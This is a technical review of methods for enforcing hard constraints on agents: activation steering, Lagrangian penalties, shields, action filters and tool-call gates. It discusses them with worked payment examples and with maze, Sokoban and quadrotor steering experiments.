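# Activation steering and runtime shields for enforcing hard constraints on agents

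## Hard constraints and the ways to enforce them

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, such as a maze, the air around a drone or a bank's payment system, and chooses an action. People who deploy agents often want certain limits to hold whatever the agent is pursuing, and there are two broad ways to enforce them. One way is to change the computation that produces the actions. Activation steering edits the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, and Lagrangian training penalises violations while the network is learning. The other way is to check each proposed action before it takes effect, using a component outside the network such as a shield, an action filter or a gate.

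Training penalties, steering and gates act at different times. Suppose a payments assistant, a language model that can call a bank's transfer function, must never transfer more than 500 dollars to one recipient in a day. It sent a plumber 100 dollars this morning, and now an invoice from the same plumber arrives for 450. A training penalty would have acted weeks earlier, by penalizing over-limit transfers while the model was learning. Steering would act while the model reads the invoice, by shifting its internal state in a direction associated with caution about payments. A gate would act after the model writes a call to transfer the 450 dollars. It would add that amount to the 100 on record and block the call before it reaches the bank, because the total exceeds 500.

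### Policies, trajectories and safety properties

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, and is usually a trained network. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of the agent. For the payments assistant, a trajectory might cover one working day.

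A hard constraint is a condition that every trajectory must satisfy at every step, no matter how much reward the agent loses by complying. A soft constraint is a condition that the designer only encourages, or that only has to hold on average.

The 500-dollar rule is also a safety property, meaning that anyone watching can recognise a violation after finitely many steps. Once the total passes 500, nothing the agent does later that day can undo the breach. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a mechanism that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a breach can enforce only safety properties. One of the paper's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, a rule that a two-state machine can track. The rule "nobody is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. Adding a maximum waiting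 time makes it one.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. "Pay each invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because any violation is evident by day 31, but a component that can only block actions cannot make the agent pay.

Whether a 450-dollar transfer breaks the daily limit depends on the agent's earlier transfers, so the state a checker uses must include the running total for each recipient. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction, which converts the requirement into a small automaton and combines it with the model of the environment. A violation is then a visit to an unsafe state.

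### Three strengths of constraint

Engineers can express a limit on transfers mathematically in several ways, some much stronger than others. The symbol c denotes a cost that the agent incurs at each step.

- **Expected cost within a budget:** the average total cost over all trajectories is at most d.
- **Bounded probability per trajectory:** the chance that a trajectory contains any violation is at most δ.
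- **No violation on any trajectory:** the condition holds at every step of every run.

The expected-cost version defines a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists it among the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

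An agent can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still break the underlying rule often. Suppose a bank's rule is that an assistant may send a plumber at most 500 dollars a day, and the assistant is equally likely to send 100 or 900 dollars on any given day. If the cost is the amount sent and the budget is 500, the expected cost is (100 + 900)/2 = 500, which is within budget, but the assistant breaks the rule on half of all days. The bank would reject this policy whether it tolerated a violation on one day in a hundred or none at all.

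Papers that use the expected-cost version sometimes state that it holds with high probability, which is easy to misread. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects keeps its *expected* cost within budget. The theorem does not specify how many individual trajectories exceed the budget.

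Counting violations instead of dollars brings a budget on expected cost closer to a limit on the probability of a violation. Let the cost c be 1 on each step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. As Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.01 on the count guarantees that at most 1% of trajectories contain one. The converse fails, because a policy that breaks the rule 20 times in 1% of trajectories has the same 1% probability of a violation but an expected count of 0.2, which is twenty times the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic requirement, although the two are not equivalent.

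With a budget of exactly zero violations, all three requirements are equivalent in theory, except on trajectories that have probability zero. Measurement can't confirm that the violation rate is zero. Even after 1,000 trial days without a violation, a rate of up to about 3 days in 1,000 is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

### Where each method acts

**Activation steering** changes a neural network's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute, while the network runs. It leaves the weights, the parameters fixed by training, unchanged. In the most common form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, the activation h becomes h + αv. Here v is a steering vector, usually the mean difference between activations on examples with and without some behaviour, and α sets the steering strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*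 (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed vector on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on what the rest of the network computes from the result. The same vector might therefore prevent one 900-dollar transfer and fail to prevent another, and no part of the procedure checks the transfer itself.

**Lagrangian training.** During reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error for reward, the designer replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost. The penalty weight λ rises while the cost exceeds its budget and falls when it does not. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. When λ is high, the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost a little. These methods need no explicit model of the environment because the agent learns about safety from experience, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022)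 names this as their main advantage over methods with firmer guarantees. The penalty applies only during training, so it cannot block a 900-dollar transfer that the trained network proposes in response to an odd invoice.

**Shields.** Engineers compute a shield from a model of the environment and a formal requirement. The shield blocks or replaces any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. For example, suppose a standing order that the agent can't cancel will pay the plumber 400 dollars this evening. A 200-dollar transfer at noon wouldn't break any limit at noon, but it would make a later breach unavoidable, so a shield whose model includes standing orders would block it. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish between shields that offer the agent only safe actions before it chooses and shields that overwrite an unsafe action after it chooses.

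**Action filters.** Motor commands are continuous, so a filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that meets a safety condition, rather than choosing from a list of permitted actions. Many filters take this condition from a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe states and stays non-negative as long as actions meet the condition. Typical conditions limit the torque on a robot's joints or set a minimum distance to the car ahead. This method works well for slowing a motor but suits payments poorly, because a filter on the payments assistant would trim the 450-dollar transfer to 400 and leave part of the invoice unpaid.

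Run-time assurance makes a larger correction by having a monitor hand control to a trusted backup controller when the learned policy's action looks unsafe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a version that simulates one step of the learned policy and switches to the backup if the backup could no longer guarantee safety from the resulting state.

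**Gates.** A language model agent acts by writing tool calls, each with a function name and arguments. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a deterministic function of the tool's name, the arguments and the current contents of the database that returns either allow or reject. It changes no data and calls no other model. Gates are useful because some tools execute any well-formed call. For example, a transfer function that checks only whether the account exists will send 900 dollars on request, without an error message. *Agentao* (2026) adds a third result, asking for confirmation before the call runs, and some gates rewrite the call. Engineers can code the checks by hand or, as in *NOMOS* (2026), have a language model compile the written rules once into a gate that runs without further model calls.

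*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) puts Lagrangian methods at the soft end of a continuum and barrier-function filters at the hard end. The filters need an accurate model, their optimisation problem must have a solution at every step, and they restrict the agent somewhat more than safety requires.

### What "verified" means

Researchers call a shield or filter "verified" when they have proved that no trajectory violates a stated requirement, provided that the environment behaves as a stated model describes and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. Brorholt and colleagues prove a result of this kind for *any* policy running under a shield, so nobody has to understand the network or try it on every possible input. Testing can often reveal failures but cannot show that there are none, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022)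 observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*.

The proof does not show whether the model and the requirement match the world. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. The 2025 article on shields gives the example of a shield that can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly.

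The same thing can happen with the payments assistant. Suppose its engineers have proved that a gate rejects every call that would take the recorded daily total for one account above 500 dollars. Payments to the plumber can still exceed the limit if the plumber has two accounts, or if the ledger updates a minute late and two 300-dollar transfers go out within that minute, each under the limit according to the record. The proof is correct in both cases, but the engineers formalised "recipient" wrongly in the first and assumed that the record was current in the second.

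Some designs watch for such a mismatch while the agent runs. The 2022 survey describes a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer in which the learner must pick from actions allowed by a strategy that has been proven safe. This restriction holds as long as the environment behaves as the proof assumed. When the environment visibly departs from those assumptions, the learner may choose other actions, including unsafe ones, because the proof no longer shows that the permitted actions are safe.

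### How small risks accumulate

Steering and penalty training usually leave some chance of a violation at every step, and agents take many steps. If each step carries the same violation probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through one step cleanly is 1 − p and the chance of getting through H steps cleanly is (1 − p)^H. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

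1 − (1 − p)^H.

With p = 0.001 and H = 1,000 this comes to about 63%.

| Violation probability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

It matters a good deal whether a probabilistic guarantee applies per step or per trajectory. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level of safety as a probability at each time step, while Wachi and colleagues and Mestres and colleagues bound the probability over the whole trajectory. A 99.9% guarantee per step still allows a violation on most 1,000-step runs. Keeping the risk of a violation during such a run to 1% requires a per-step violation probability of about 1 in 100,000.

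Risk can build up under a shield that permits small risks. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that takes four steps and at each one can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must be at most 10%, so the agent may take the risky action only once. But a shield that checks at each step only whether the agent could stay within 10% *from then on* will permit the risky action every time. An agent that takes it all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. To enforce the original requirement, the shield must track the risk already taken, which they describe as more conservative and hard to compute.

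Real steps are rarely independent, so the average violation rate per step barely constrains the share of trajectories that contain a violation. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 steps again, that share is only 0.1% if one trajectory in a thousand violates the rule at every step and the rest never do. It is 100% if every trajectory violates the rule exactly once, at a random step. The inequality from Wachi and colleagues, which doesn't require independence, limits the risk for the trajectory to at most H × p. An engineer who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore split an allowed risk δ into δ/H per step and be safe, though this may be over-cautious. The formula for independent steps becomes exact if p at each step is replaced by the probability of a violation *given that none has happened yet*. The probability of a clean trajectory is then the product of the resulting probabilities of a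 clean step.

Reddy and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's outcomes can cluster by task. They ran a small model, gpt-4o-mini, five times on each of 50 airline customer-service tasks, and it succeeded on 29.6% of the runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded all five times on about 0.2% of tasks. It did so on 8.0%. The experimenters had set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, and they measured successes across repeated runs rather than violations within one run. Still, if violations cluster by task in the same way, an average violation rate will overstate the risk for a customer with ordinary requests and greatly understate it for one whose requests trigger the fault.

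Mistakes in a verified component are an extreme case of this dependence. The gate that counts by account number stops every over-limit payment to a single account, but it passes any payment split between the plumber's two accounts so that each part stays under 500 dollars. Its failure rate depends on how often people split payments, which a p measured on ordinary invoices doesn't estimate.

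## Editing the plans inside maze and Sokoban agents

Small game-playing agents are useful for studying how activation steering affects an agent's plan, because researchers can read parts of the plan from the activations, edit those activations and watch where the agent goes. These edits often change the plan, but sometimes the agent ignores an edit, or follows it for a few steps and then goes back to a route it would have favored without the edit.

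### A maze agent redirected by one activation

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so going to the cheese and to the top right earned the same reward, and the network learned to do both. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent reached it in 71% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged.

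A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The experimenters found by inspection that 11 of these channels had high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they overwrote the 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the cheese's location.

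The researchers then changed a single activation, setting one point in one channel to 5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

The study measured how well this worked by the average probability of each step toward a target square, which is not a success rate. For each target, the experimenters took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path. Averaged over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to a square ten steps away only about 1.3% of the time (0.647^10). It could still get there after a wrong turn, so its chance of arriving eventually is higher. The experimenters removed the cheese for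 these measurements, so the edit did not have to compete with it.

Success depended heavily on the target square. The agent was easy to steer to squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, but the probability of reaching a target fell with its distance from that route. When the experimenters copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the cheese's position also affects the agent through circuits the experimenters had not found.

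Mini and colleagues also tried steering vectors, but oddly, each worked in only one direction. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it, the natural way to try to make the corner off limits, did not keep the agent away.

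### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The maze edits changed the agent's destination, and later work on Sokoban also changed its route. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. Its three layers run three times before every move, and each layer keeps a separate set of activations for every square of the board. It learned by reinforcement learning, without a simulator of the game to plan with. It received a small penalty for each step and rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level.

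Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent still plans. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to predict for each square the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer held for that square, and had only 160 weights.

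The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually connected into routes from boxes to targets, often within the first few steps of a level. The predictions also became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute before acting.

Working in parallel on their own trained copy of the network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a box probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But a probe can predict a move from information that the network never uses to choose it, so both groups edited the activations to see whether the behaviour changed.

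### Writing a different route into the plan

The probe's weights for an answer such as "left" form a vector, and Bush and colleagues added that vector to the activations for the chosen square. This is ordinary activation steering applied to one square at a time.

They built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The edit had two parts:

- At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route.
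- They added a direction vector at the start of the long route, and kept adding it until the agent had made that first move.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the agent chose between routes for itself, and in another 200 it chose between routes for a box. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. As a control, the experimenters repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

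| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vector | Agent's path: random vector | Box's route: probe vector | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Share of 200 levels solved by the long route, averaged over five vectors of each kind, from Bush and colleagues.*

The probe vectors clearly beat the random ones, but in five of the six comparisons the random vectors still sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of levels. For the agent's path, the standard deviation across the five random vectors was over 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked often and others hardly at all. Some of the probe vectors' success may therefore come from disturbing the short route, regardless of what the vectors represent. The cleanest evidence that their meaning matters comes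 from the box edits at layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%.

Weak edits did little, and very strong ones pushed the activations so far from their usual range that the success rate fell. Leaving out the "never" vectors also lowered the success rate, especially for the agent's own path.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unaided, but adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve some.

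Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using difficult levels from a standard collection and changing one move at a time. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value, and they set the scores for the other directions to zero. Across 24,000 data points, box edits produced the intended move 49.3% of the time and agent edits 7.1%.

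Many of the box edits failed because the agent tended to follow an edit only when the push would not cause an obvious deadlock, such as leaving a box stuck against a wall when its target was elsewhere. The experimenters therefore added a more generous measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. On this measure, the success rate was 82.5% for box edits and 20.7% for agent edits.

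The 7.1% here and the more than 90% for agent paths in the handcrafted levels come from very different tests. Bush and colleagues edited many squares over many steps, in levels where the boxes were all in one region and the agent only had to choose how to walk there. In ordinary levels, the agent's movements mostly follow from its plans for the boxes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the channels for agent movement affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

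That later study did not need probes, because it found that individual channels store the planned moves directly. On 10,000 moves, editing the box channels could produce a different move 86.3% of the time by the generous measure. Editing the channels that pass the chosen move to the network's output did so 99.7% of the time. Even that success rate would be a weak guarantee over a long run, because if 0.3% of edits failed independently, at least one would fail in about 30% of episodes that lasted the full 120 steps.

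### When the agent replans

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that, in most cases where they had imposed an inefficient plan, the agent worked out a better one and followed it once the editing stopped. In one nearly empty level, they used box edits to dictate the first four steps of a roundabout route. The agent followed the route for those four steps, then switched to a simpler path on the fifth, when no edit was in place.

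A different level offered two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the experimenters edited the plan on the first step only, the agent kept to the path they had chosen. These are single examples, but they suggest that a brief edit can settle a choice between equal options, and that its effect may not last when the imposed route is worse.

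The 2025 study describes a mechanism that would explain both results. Each time the layers run, they extend planned paths from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, the one with a slight early lead eliminated the other within a couple of steps.

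An edit strengthens one of the competing routes. If the routes are evenly matched, that can be enough to decide between them, and the winning route then sustains itself. If the imposed route is worse, the board and the activations on neighbouring squares continue to favour the other one after the edit ends. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who edited only the square that the box or agent currently occupied, similarly suspected that contradictory information left on other squares might explain both the replanning and the refusals to cause a deadlock. Editing those squares too might therefore make the effect last longer.

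### An edited plan as a constraint

In these experiments, Bush and colleagues came closest to forbidding a Sokoban agent from stepping on particular squares when they added the "never" vector to every square of the short route at every step. The best version, which also used the direction vector, sent the agent the long way in 98.8% of levels. The agent solved at most 1.2% of levels by the short route, since levels it didn't solve at all also counted as failures. For boxes, this upper limit was 19.4%.

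Those rates are useful for steering, but the agent can still enter the square. The edit changes one input to a computation that training has shaped to earn reward and, as with any steering vector, nothing checks the chosen move afterwards. The edit is also least dependable when breaking the rule would help the agent finish the level, which is the only time the rule needs enforcing.

The researchers were testing whether the agents acted on the decoded plans, not whether edits could enforce constraints, so none of this is a failure of the studies. An edit that works 80% of the time, compared with 4% for a random vector, is strong evidence that the activations influence the plan and that the plan influences behaviour.

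Finding a plan also seems easier than controlling it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published answers. On average, the research agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at using them to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour.

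Researchers have begun to try similar edits on other kinds of agent. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that changes a driving model's prediction of another vehicle's path to see whether the model changes its own planned path to avoid the vehicle. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a language model's activations at one layer with those from a run in which the agent or its goal was somewhere else. The model's chosen action did not change in any of 456 runs. Information about the locations may have reached the output by other routes, as the cheese's location did in the maze network.

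## Editing activations to prevent quadrotor collisions

The maze and Sokoban researchers edited activations to find out how their agents plan. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) edited activations to keep small drones from hitting obstacles or each other. Their best edit prevented about nine in ten collisions in a set of difficult simulated flights. Variants that differed from it in one setting produced more than ten times as many collisions as no edit.

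### The frozen policy and the two networks added to it

The drones are quadrotors, which fly on four rotors. Their navigation policy comes from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, who trained it by reinforcement learning to fly each quadrotor to a goal in a room full of columns. At every step the network receives:

- the robot's own state, which includes its velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and position relative to the goal
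- the relative positions and velocities of the two nearest quadrotors
- a 3 × 3 grid of distances to nearby obstacles.

The network encodes the three inputs separately, then combines them in a layer of 30 activations, which later layers convert into thrust levels for the rotors. The reward penalised collisions, and the experimenters often restarted training from 1.5 seconds before a crash to give the policy more practice at avoiding one. When eight robots flew together, about 5% still hit something at least once per episode.

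Das and colleagues added two small networks that act while this network runs, and left its weights unchanged. One is a classifier that flags activations that usually precede a collision. To train it, they recorded flights and labelled an activation unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps, which is 2.5 seconds at the real quadrotors' 100 steps per second. The classifier is right about 98% of the time.

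The other is a gated recurrent unit, a simple kind of recurrent network, trained only on the steps leading up to collisions. It uses the three most recent activations to predict the activation ten steps later, or at impact if that comes sooner. Once the classifier has flagged three steps in a row, this prediction replaces the current activation, except for the components that encode the robot's own motion.

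The edit is meant to make the policy react to danger early. If a quadrotor is heading for a column, the predicted activation resembles the one the network would normally compute a tenth of a second later, when the column is closer. The later layers respond as if the column were already that close, so the quadrotor turns away sooner. As soon as the classifier stops flagging danger, the policy runs unedited again.

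Two further results fit this explanation. When the experimenters replaced flagged activations with similar ones recorded before earlier crashes, without any predicting network, collisions fell by about half. Editing also worked better with more warning. With a classifier trained to flag only the last 50 steps before a collision, 1,124 collisions remained, compared with 714 for 100 steps and 583 for 250.

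### Results on flights chosen because they crash

Das and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 2,600 configurations of eight simulated quadrotors in a 10-metre cube with columns. They chose only configurations in which the base policy caused at least one collision. They also removed the random noise from the simulator so that the base policy would cause the same collisions on every replay.

The edits reduced collisions by 89.6%, from 5,623 (2.2 per run) to 583. They made 2,175 of the 2,600 runs collision-free (83.7%, though the paper prints 82.7%). The other 425 runs (16.3%) still had at least one collision.

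The success rate, meaning the share of robots that reached their goals without colliding, rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The 583 collisions involved at most 1,166 of the 20,800 robots flown, or 5.6%, so roughly 30% of the robots did not collide but still failed to reach their goals. Some of these robots might also have failed under the base policy.

The experimenters chose only configurations in which the base policy crashed, so 16.3% does not estimate how often edited quadrotors would crash in ordinary flight. This selection also meant that the number of collision-free runs started at zero and could only go up. Even an edit that raised total collisions to 67,951 made 128 runs collision-free, perhaps just because it moved the robots off the exact paths on which they had crashed.

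Das and colleagues excluded safe flights from the test set because they expected the edits to rarely activate there, so the test cannot show whether the edits cause crashes on flights that would have been safe. The classifier is 99.3% accurate on safe trajectories, and an edit needs three flags in a row. They describe performance on safe flights as effectively identical to the base policy's, but they support this with the classifier's accuracy, not a count of collisions.

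Because most flights are safe, editing could cause more crashes than it prevents even if it rarely disrupts a safe flight. Suppose the base policy crashes in 1% of ordinary runs, about the rate the same group later measured for a policy of this design. If editing prevents 83.7% of those crashes, it removes 0.84 crashes per 100 runs. It would then increase the total number of crashes if it caused one in more than about 0.85% of the runs that would otherwise be safe.

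The figure of 583 probably also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the experimenters chose the warning time, the prediction horizon and the activations to edit by comparing results on these same 2,600 configurations. However, collisions also fell substantially when they flew each configuration ten more times with the noise restored, so the improvement did not depend on the noiseless simulator.

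### Edits that multiplied collisions

The same experiments give unusually clear evidence that editing activations can do harm.

| Edit | Collisions in 2,600 runs | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 2.2 |
| Recurrent prediction, 10 steps ahead, own-motion components untouched | 583 | 0.2 |
| Similar activations from earlier crashes | 2,678 | 1.0 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 2,896 | 1.1 |
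| Autoencoder reconstruction | 37,749 | 14.5 |
| Recurrent prediction, 30 steps ahead | 60,547 | 23.3 |
| Recurrent prediction, all components of the layer | 67,951 | 26.1 |

*Results from Das and colleagues (2025); collisions per run calculated from the totals.*

A quadrotor can collide several times in one run because the base policy can often recover and keep flying. These totals therefore overstate how many runs had collisions, but with an average of 26 collisions per run, the quadrotors were almost certainly out of control.

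Replacing all 30 activations, including those for the robot's own motion, gave the worst result in the table, with 12 times as many collisions as no edit. Das and colleagues attribute this to disruption of the robot's dynamics. A quadrotor stays level only through constant correction, and this policy sets the rotor thrusts itself, using the robot's orientation and rate of rotation. If an edit replaces those values with a forecast, the network corrects a tilt the robot doesn't have yet, or stops correcting one it still has. The robot then tilts further, and the next correction starts from a worse position. A wrong value for the distance to a column is much less dangerous, because the network can still balance the robot during an unnecessary detour.

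The experimenters could protect the own-motion components only because this layer represents them separately from the robot's surroundings. Editing the next layer, where the two are already mixed, gave even worse results.

Leaving the own-motion components unchanged was not enough to keep collisions low. The forecast 30 steps ahead did not change them, but it still produced 60,547 collisions, 104 times as many as the forecast 10 steps ahead. On the real quadrotors, the two settings would differ by a fifth of a second. Das and colleagues suggest that a distant forecast differs from the activations the policy normally computes, so the later layers respond unpredictably.

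An autoencoder compresses an activation and then reconstructs it. The experimenters hoped that the reconstruction would move unsafe activations closer to safe ones, but the autoencoder produced nearly seven times as many collisions as the unedited policy. Two other ways of compressing the activations reduced collisions modestly, to 3,355 and 3,766.

A sparse autoencoder instead expresses an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Das and colleagues looked for features associated with unsafe behaviour and steered them. This cut collisions by 48%, but the results varied greatly with the settings, and some settings made the robots unstable. One likely cause is that some of the chosen features also carried information about the robot's own motion.

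Small reconstruction errors can also disable much larger robot policies. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One of them, OpenVLA, completed 68% of its simulated tasks, but it completed none after the experimenters replaced the activations at one middle layer with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variance. The arm typically stopped moving, and since the scene then stayed the same, nothing prompted it to start again. A second model, π0.5, still completed at least 95% of its tasks after the same kind of replacement at every layer tested. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is more fragile because it picks each movement from 256 discrete levels, so a small error can change the level, while π0.5 outputs continuous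 movements.

### Edits learned by reinforcement learning

A follow-up, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate network to choose the edits. The edits apply to the same layer of 30 activations that had given such bad results when it was replaced wholesale. A sparse autoencoder splits the layer into features, and the experimenters select the few that correlate best with the behaviour they want to change. At each step, the new network takes the robot's situation as input and outputs a multiplier and an offset for each selected feature. It learns by trial and error in the simulator, with a reward for the desired behaviour and a heavy penalty for crashes.

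The aim this time was to add new behaviour without losing the policy's ability to avoid collisions. The edits worked well for the three behaviours tested, but crashes became more frequent.

| Task | Episodes with a crash, base policy | Episodes with a crash, learned edits | Effect on the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set velocity profile | 1.0% | 1.3% | Average error fell from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s |
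| Fly in square formations | 0.5% | 1.5% | Formation error fell from 0.280 to 0.086 |
| Stay out of view of cameras | 0.9% | 4.5% | Sightings per episode fell from 3,597 to 1,151 |

*Averages over 1,000 episodes with eight quadrotors, from Das and colleagues (2026). Crash rates are 100% minus the reported collision-free rate.*

The difference in the first row, 13 crashes against 10, could easily be chance. In the camera task, the crash rate rose fivefold. The penalty for crashing was only one term in the reward, so fewer sightings could make up for a few more crashes, as can happen with any soft constraint. Over 100 independent flights in formation, the edited policy's crash rate of 1.5% gives a 78% chance of at least one crash, compared with 39% at the base policy's 0.5%.

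Other designs fared much worse on the formation task:

- Pushing the activations along one fixed direction, as an ordinary steering vector does, led to crashes in 77.7% of episodes.
- Learning to edit all 30 activations directly, without the sparse autoencoder, led to crashes in 33.4%.
- Drawing the edits from an unbounded distribution during learning led to crashes in 97.4%.
- Squeezing that distribution into the permitted range led to crashes in every episode. Das and colleagues attribute this to edits that piled up at the extremes of the range.

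Retraining is not obviously a safer way to add a behaviour than editing activations. When Das and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base policy's weights for formation flying, the fine-tuned policy crashed in 6.5% of episodes and held formation less well than the edited policy. But they state that they have no formal guarantee of safety or stability for the edited system.

Other groups are applying similar methods to robot arms, mostly to help them complete tasks. *RoboIRS* (2026) builds steering vectors from successful and failed attempts, and these raised π0.5's success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 44.4% to 66.2%. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a learned controller to adjust the strength of the edits as the arm moves, for example to keep the arm high enough to clear an obstacle.

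### Why not use a barrier-function filter?

Quadrotors usually avoid obstacles with an action filter based on a control barrier function, which corrects unsafe motor commands. Das and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for editing activations instead. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it needs accurate positions for the robot, its neighbours and the obstacles. Its computation and communication grow with team size, and combining it with a learned policy usually means changing the policy's architecture. Huang and colleagues also consider barrier methods generally more conservative than planners that look further ahead, which limits the barrier methods' performance in cluttered rooms.

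The computing argument has some merit. The two added networks together have fewer than 10,000 parameters and take less than a millisecond per step on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. For comparison, *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that ran 250 times a second on a much more powerful onboard computer and got the quadrotor's state from a motion-capture system. The quadrotor made three flights among nine obstacles without a collision.

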